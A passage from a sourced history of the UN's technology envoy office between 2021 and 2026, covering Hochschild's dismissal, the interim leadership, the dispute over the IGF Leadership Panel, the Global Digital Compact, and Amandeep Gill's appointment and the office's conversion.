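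AP noted that the case had reportedly focused more on bullying and the treatment of subordinates than on sexual harassment. These accounts would be compatible if OIOS upheld complaints about how he managed people but found too little evidence for the rest. That would fit PassBlue's report, the colleagues' letter and the terms of his apology. But the UN published no findings, so nobody outside the process can confirm his statement that the allegations of sexual harassment and financial misconduct failed, and his dismissal does not show that OIOS upheld them.

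After hearing about Hochschild's leave, APC had added a note to its message of congratulations, calling for a transparent investigation with due process and justice for all parties. Confidentiality can protect women who fear retaliation as well as an accused official's reputation, but in this case it left both sides arguing through anonymous briefings and open letters. Hochschild thought the system had denied him a fair hearing. A month before his appointment, Purna Sen, who had worked on harassment at UN Women, had made nearly the opposite criticism of the UN in general. She told the Guardian, in remarks that POLITICO quoted, that the presumption of innocence had turned into distrust of people who complain.

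Hochschild said he was considering taking the dismissal to the Dispute Tribunal. An expert on UN law had told PassBlue that a final decision on his contract could take years. No ruling in his name on the contract or the dismissal appears to be public.

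## The office without an envoy, January 2021 to June 2022

The Office of the Envoy began drawing on its budget in February 2021, a few days after its envoy went on leave. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano ran it for the next seventeen months. Spatolisano, an Italian who had been the European Union's ambassador to the OECD and UNESCO, was already assistant secretary-general for policy coordination in the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), and she kept that job. According to ITU's *Maria-Francesca Spatolisano*, she was officer-in-charge from the beginning of February 2021 and acting envoy from January 2022. She held both titles "in her personal capacity", according to both ITU and her UN profile, *Ms. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, Assistant Secretary-General*. This presumably means that DESA itself had not taken over the office.

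Yu Ping Chan oversaw the team's daily work on the Roadmap. She had already led the digital cooperation team under Hochschild, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*.

The UN does not seem to have published a description of an acting head's powers. Spatolisano and her staff could hold consultations, report on progress and bring UN bodies together, which was most of what the mandate allowed an envoy to do. Her other job, at DESA, helped with the IGF because DESA oversees the IGF's secretariat. But she had to do both jobs, and she ranked one level below the envoy. She also did not know who would take over or when, which made it hard to promise donors or governments anything about the following year. PassBlue reported in autumn 2021 that Guterres apparently could not name Hochschild's successor until the investigation ended, and that the office's Twitter account still listed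 Hochschild as envoy.

### Work on the Roadmap

The April 2021 progress report from the United Nations covers nine fields besides AI. The office did not lead any of them alone.

| Field | Who led | The office's part |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | ITU and UNICEF | Supported their consultations |
| Digital inclusion | UN Women, Mexico and Canada | Coordinated the work |
| Digital public goods | Digital Public Goods Alliance | Explored joint research |
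| Digital training | ITU and the UN Development Programme | None mentioned |
| Human rights | UN human rights office | None mentioned |
| Environment | UN Environment Programme and partners | None mentioned |
| Trust and security | UN Secretariat | Not specified |
| Help for UN country teams | UN Development Coordination Office | Belonged to the response team |
| IGF reform | DESA and the IGF's secretariat | Helped run the consultation |

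The office's staff were most active on inclusion and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). They wrote the report and had no reason to leave out their own work, so this is probably a fair picture.

The most impressive numbers came from Giga, the UNICEF and ITU project to connect every school to the internet. By March 2021 Giga had mapped over 800,000 schools, and 19 countries had formally joined. It had connected almost 3,000 schools in pilot projects in Kenya, Sierra Leone, Kazakhstan, Brazil and the eastern Caribbean. That is fewer than one in 250 of the schools on the map, though some of the others will have been online already. Connecting schools costs much more than mapping them. ITU estimated that connecting the remaining 3 billion people aged ten and over by 2030 would cost $428 billion, and Giga was still looking for a way to finance its share. Guterres had endorsed Giga in the Roadmap,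 but the project belonged to the two agencies, so its results are little evidence of what the envoy's office achieved.

The office was coordinating an attempt to define and measure inclusion. UN Women and the two governments wanted scorecards on the social side of internet access to help governments find the groups they were missing. The office's round table was also planning a "network of networks" for organisations that work with different marginalised groups. Both the scorecards and the network were still plans in April 2021.

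Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT had set up the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which was writing a standard for open software, data and AI models. People had submitted more than 500 products for its database. The envoy's office was considering research with the alliance, GitHub and others on how to fund such goods and on their implications for ethics and human rights. ITU and the UN Development Programme were listing digital training schemes, as a first step towards a service that would match governments with trainers.

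The UN human rights office was still coordinating the guidance on checking new technologies for harm. Guterres had launched the office's website collecting what UN human rights bodies had said about the digital world. An environmental coalition that included the German and Kenyan authorities had started work on 31 March, less than a month before the report came out.

Trust and security had progressed least. The Secretariat was still "exploring" the global statement that Guterres had softened in the Roadmap. As evidence of support, the office's staff cited a letter that over seventy organisations and prominent people had sent to the president of the General Assembly "in September 2021", five months after the report was published. The letter itself, the Web Foundation's *Calling on the UN to prioritise digital trust and security* (2020), is dated 22 September 2020. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's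 *Calling on the UN General Assembly to prioritize digital trust and security* gives the number of signatories as over eighty. The letter lists 72 organisations, including Microsoft and Siemens, and 16 individuals, so the figure of over seventy probably counts only the organisations.

The signatories argued that a statement would draw attention to the UN's existing talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. But they were writing before the office existed, and the report cites no later sign of support. It also names no government that had agreed to sponsor a text. The undated UN web page *Promoting trust and security in the digital environment* describes the consultations as "ongoing".

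### The fight over the IGF

The office met its strongest opposition over a plan to give the IGF a high-level body. The IGF already had a Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society plan the annual meeting as equals. In paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap, Guterres proposed adding a "strategic and empowered" body that would address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up to the IGF's discussions and pass on policy proposals to the organisations that make rules.

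Supporters of the new body argued that the IGF lacked political weight. Germany and the United Arab Emirates, the government champions for this part of the Roadmap, had written an options paper on the subject in 2020 with Hochschild's office. EuroDIG's summary of the paper listed weak leadership, little political advocacy and too few senior officials at meetings among the IGF's problems. In February 2021 a senior UN official, probably Spatolisano, told the MAG that the new body could reach people who mattered to the internet but had not joined the discussion, according to an IGF (2021) transcript. Supporters hoped that a minister who had sat on the body would take the IGF's ideas back to their own government.

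DESA and the IGF's secretariat, working with the envoy's office, held a public consultation on the plan from 24 February to 9 March 2021. They received 84 contributions, which the IGF's *Consultations on paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021) summarises. Companies broadly agreed on a body inside the MAG. Governments, civil society and the technical community were each divided, with some in each group strongly against any new body. Creating the new body within the MAG had the most support overall. Some respondents wanted it to turn the IGF's discussions into policy recommendations, which others firmly rejected.

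The harshest critics wanted no such body at all. On 8 March the Just Net Coalition and others sent Guterres a letter, and more than 170 groups had endorsed it by the next day. ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance* reprints it. In 2005, governments at the World Summit on the Information Society had set up two separate processes: the IGF, where everyone could discuss policy, and "enhanced cooperation", through which governments would make it. States had never agreed on how to organise the second, and the coalition feared that an "empowered" IGF body would fill the gap and let companies help write the rules for their own industry. The coalition also saw a hint of "pay to play" in a MAG working group's suggestion that senior members of the body might have "a bigger incentive" to consider funding the IGF's secretariat.

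The letter's strong interpretation rests on a few words. Guterres had proposed to "relay" policy ideas to organisations that could have ignored them. But his wording was vague enough to allow that interpretation, and companies with staff and money to spare would have found it easier than most to use any influence the body acquired.

Other civil society groups would accept a new body on certain conditions. In APC's *Consultations on the interpretation of paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap* (2021), sixteen organisations, including Access Now and the Internet Society, asked the office to weigh the costs and benefits first, arguing that the IGF's main weakness was a lack of resources. They opposed any structure outside the IGF and any body that made decisions for the IGF community.

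Chan and the head of the IGF's secretariat moderated a briefing on the revised plan on 14 June. The body would now consist of ministers, chief executives and people of similar standing, who would meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it. Guterres would make the final decision. Participants asked why the UN seemed to be placing the body outside the MAG when most support had been for the opposite approach (IGF, 2021). Some objected that ministers and chief executives would have little time for the work, so UN staff would end up speaking for the IGF. This was a shrewd objection, because the body was supposed to draw its influence from its members' high rank, which also made them less likely to attend. UN officials replied that the body would support the MAG and bring decision-makers into the IGF, and promised to review the points about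 transparency and money.

Guterres went ahead, and on 8 November 2021 the IGF's secretariat, at his executive office's request, invited nominations for a "Leadership Panel", with three weeks to reply. Two academics and campaigners, Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech and Parminder Jeet Singh, wrote to ask him to withdraw it. Singh (2021) circulated their letter on 24 November in *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel* and urged other groups not to nominate anybody.

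Singh's Just Net Coalition wanted governments to make digital policy and feared the companies, while the Internet Governance Project complained of "governmental domination" of a forum where everybody was supposed to be equal. But both disliked the idea of placing a select group above the rest.

Singh also wrote that an "overwhelming number" of responses to the consultation had opposed such a structure. The official summary does not report opposition on that scale, but it supports his narrower complaint that Guterres had passed over the most popular option. No boycott followed. Singh reported that one civil society nomination process had collapsed for lack of interest, while APC, which shared the fear of top-down control, put forward candidates but made their participation conditional on a democratic process.

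Guterres appointed the Leadership Panel's ten members in 2022, after Gill had become envoy. According to the IGF's list of members, Vint Cerf chairs the panel and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa is vice-chair. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, whom governments had proposed as envoy in 2020, also got a seat. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* lists five more people who sit on the panel by virtue of their office, including the MAG's chair and the envoy.

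The critics did not get the structure they wanted, but they had more success in limiting the panel's powers. According to Digital Watch, the Leadership Panel advises on the IGF's strategy, promotes its work, helps to raise money and exchanges ideas with other forums. Its task of coordinating follow-up was reduced to highlighting "possible follow-up actions". The panel is far weaker than the global regulator the Just Net Coalition had feared, and also rather weaker than the "empowered" body Guterres had proposed. The panel's members still both raise money and give advice, which participants in the June briefing had called a potential conflict of interest.

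### *Our Common Agenda* and the Global Digital Compact

In September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on international cooperation as a whole. It responded to the declaration that member states had adopted for the UN's 75th anniversary, and proposed a Summit of the Future and a Global Digital Compact. The compact would set out shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future.

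The Compact changed the office's prospects. The Roadmap was the Secretary-General's own report, and he had given most of its actions to other agencies. The Compact would be a single text adopted by member states, and no agency had a prior claim to it. Gathering views, preparing proposals and keeping companies and civil society involved while governments negotiated suited a small office whose staff had spent two years running consultations. By 19 November, the office was presenting the proposal to outsiders in its *Progress made in WSIS implementation & follow-up* (2021). Global Partners Digital expected the office to play "an important role in supporting" the Compact's development.

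The office's role was to support the Compact, since governments would decide what went in it. Most of the work came after Gill's arrival. Guterres set out possible objectives in the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), and member states adopted the Compact in September 2024. The argument about top-down control continued in these talks. In July 2024 Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and other engineers asked Guterres and his envoy to keep internet governance "bottom-up", according to the technical experts' *Press Release* (2024). Cerf could hardly be called hostile to the UN, since Guterres had picked him for the Leadership Panel.

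### The second search

By the autumn of 2021 Guterres was preparing to replace Hochschild. PassBlue's sources said he had discussed filling the post by the end of the year with a European Union official, and that many European countries were competing for it. Unlike the first time, the UN published a vacancy notice, *Envoy on Technology* (2021), on 16 December, with a deadline of 27 January 2022. Hochschild was still under contract when the notice came out, and the UN announced his dismissal the day before applications closed.

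The notice left the envoy's job largely unchanged, but it explicitly listed fundraising as a duty, along with managing a trust fund for the office. Applicants needed to be a "recognized global digital thought leader" with knowledge of subjects such as AI, digital rights or security, and Guterres especially welcomed applications from women. He also wanted someone able to work "harmoniously" in a team, a common requirement in job advertisements but one especially relevant to this post.

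Shortlisted candidates would go through reference and background checks, declare their financial and other interests, and state that they had committed no crimes or human rights violations. The notice does not mention a check for workplace complaints, which had ended the first appointment, though the background checks may have covered them.

Civil society groups welcomed the open call. In APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders' Position Paper on the modalities for the appointment* (2022), dated the day of the application deadline, ninety organisations also asked Guterres to publish the names of all applicants, then the shortlist and the dates of each step. They asked him to advertise the post more widely and consider extending the deadline. They took the Human Rights Council's procedure for choosing independent experts as their model, although they accepted that the envoy was not one.

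Global Partners Digital complained that the call did not appear on the office's web page and had run over the holidays. It had heard rumours that one of the front-runners did not know about the call. The UN had indicated that it would not share information about applicants. Access Now pressed for transparency again on 10 February.

The UN had a case for keeping applicants' names private. A serving minister or ambassador might not apply if a failed application would become public, and the notice had promised "the strictest confidence". This argument is weaker for keeping a shortlist private and does not apply to a timetable. The notice also described applications as a supplement to Guterres's "search and consultations", so he could choose someone who had not applied.

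Guterres announced Gill's appointment on 10 June 2022, and Gill took up the post in mid-July, according to GESDA's *Amandeep Singh Gill*. Gill was by then running a Geneva research project on AI and digital health. The announcement, which WSA (2022) reprinted, credits him with helping to secure international recommendations on AI in autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, when he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. It also credits him with work on UNESCO's draft AI ethics text. He had a degree in electronics and a doctorate on how diplomats learn about nuclear issues.

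*UN Appoints Envoy on Technology*, a client note from the consultancy Access Partnership, describes the choice of Gill as well received but surprising, because observers had expected a European.

The critics of 2020 got much of what they had wanted in an envoy. Gill knew technology policy far better than Hochschild had claimed to, understood the UN and had experience of getting governments to agree. He was not a career UN official, as some governments had wanted, though he had run the Panel's secretariat. But his record was in arms control and AI, and the announcement gives little sign of the familiarity with internet standards that civil society had asked for, which the notice had not required.

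Guterres advertised the post and published criteria, but when he announced Gill's appointment he did not name other candidates or explain why Gill was the best of them. It is unclear whether Gill applied through the open call. He had been available since 2020, when governments put him forward.

### The successor office

Member states gave the office a firmer basis in the Global Digital Compact, where they asked Guterres for a proposal on its future. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly approved converting it into the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* lists five tasks for the new office. Three already appeared in the Roadmap and the vacancy notice: acting as a focal point, hosting policy discussions and advising UN leaders on technology. The other two are following up the Compact and strengthening coordination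 across the UN system. The coordination task expands one in the vacancy notice, which asked the envoy to coordinate the Roadmap's activities with other UN bodies.

Guterres asked for ten new posts, including a director. The General Assembly's budget advisers recommended against all ten and thought converting existing posts would be enough to start with, apparently so that the regular budget would pay for them. They also wanted a map of the UN's coordination bodies to avoid duplication, much as UN officials had in 2020. The Assembly followed their advice.

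Gill still leads the office in 2026. He has been under-secretary-general and special envoy for digital and emerging technologies since 1 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Who we are*. The office guides the Compact's implementation and supports the scientific panel and the governmental dialogue on AI that came out of it. Chan, who had kept the Roadmap going under Hochschild and Spatolisano, now heads digital partnerships at the UN Development Programme's centre in Singapore, according to ITU's *Yuping Chan* (2026).
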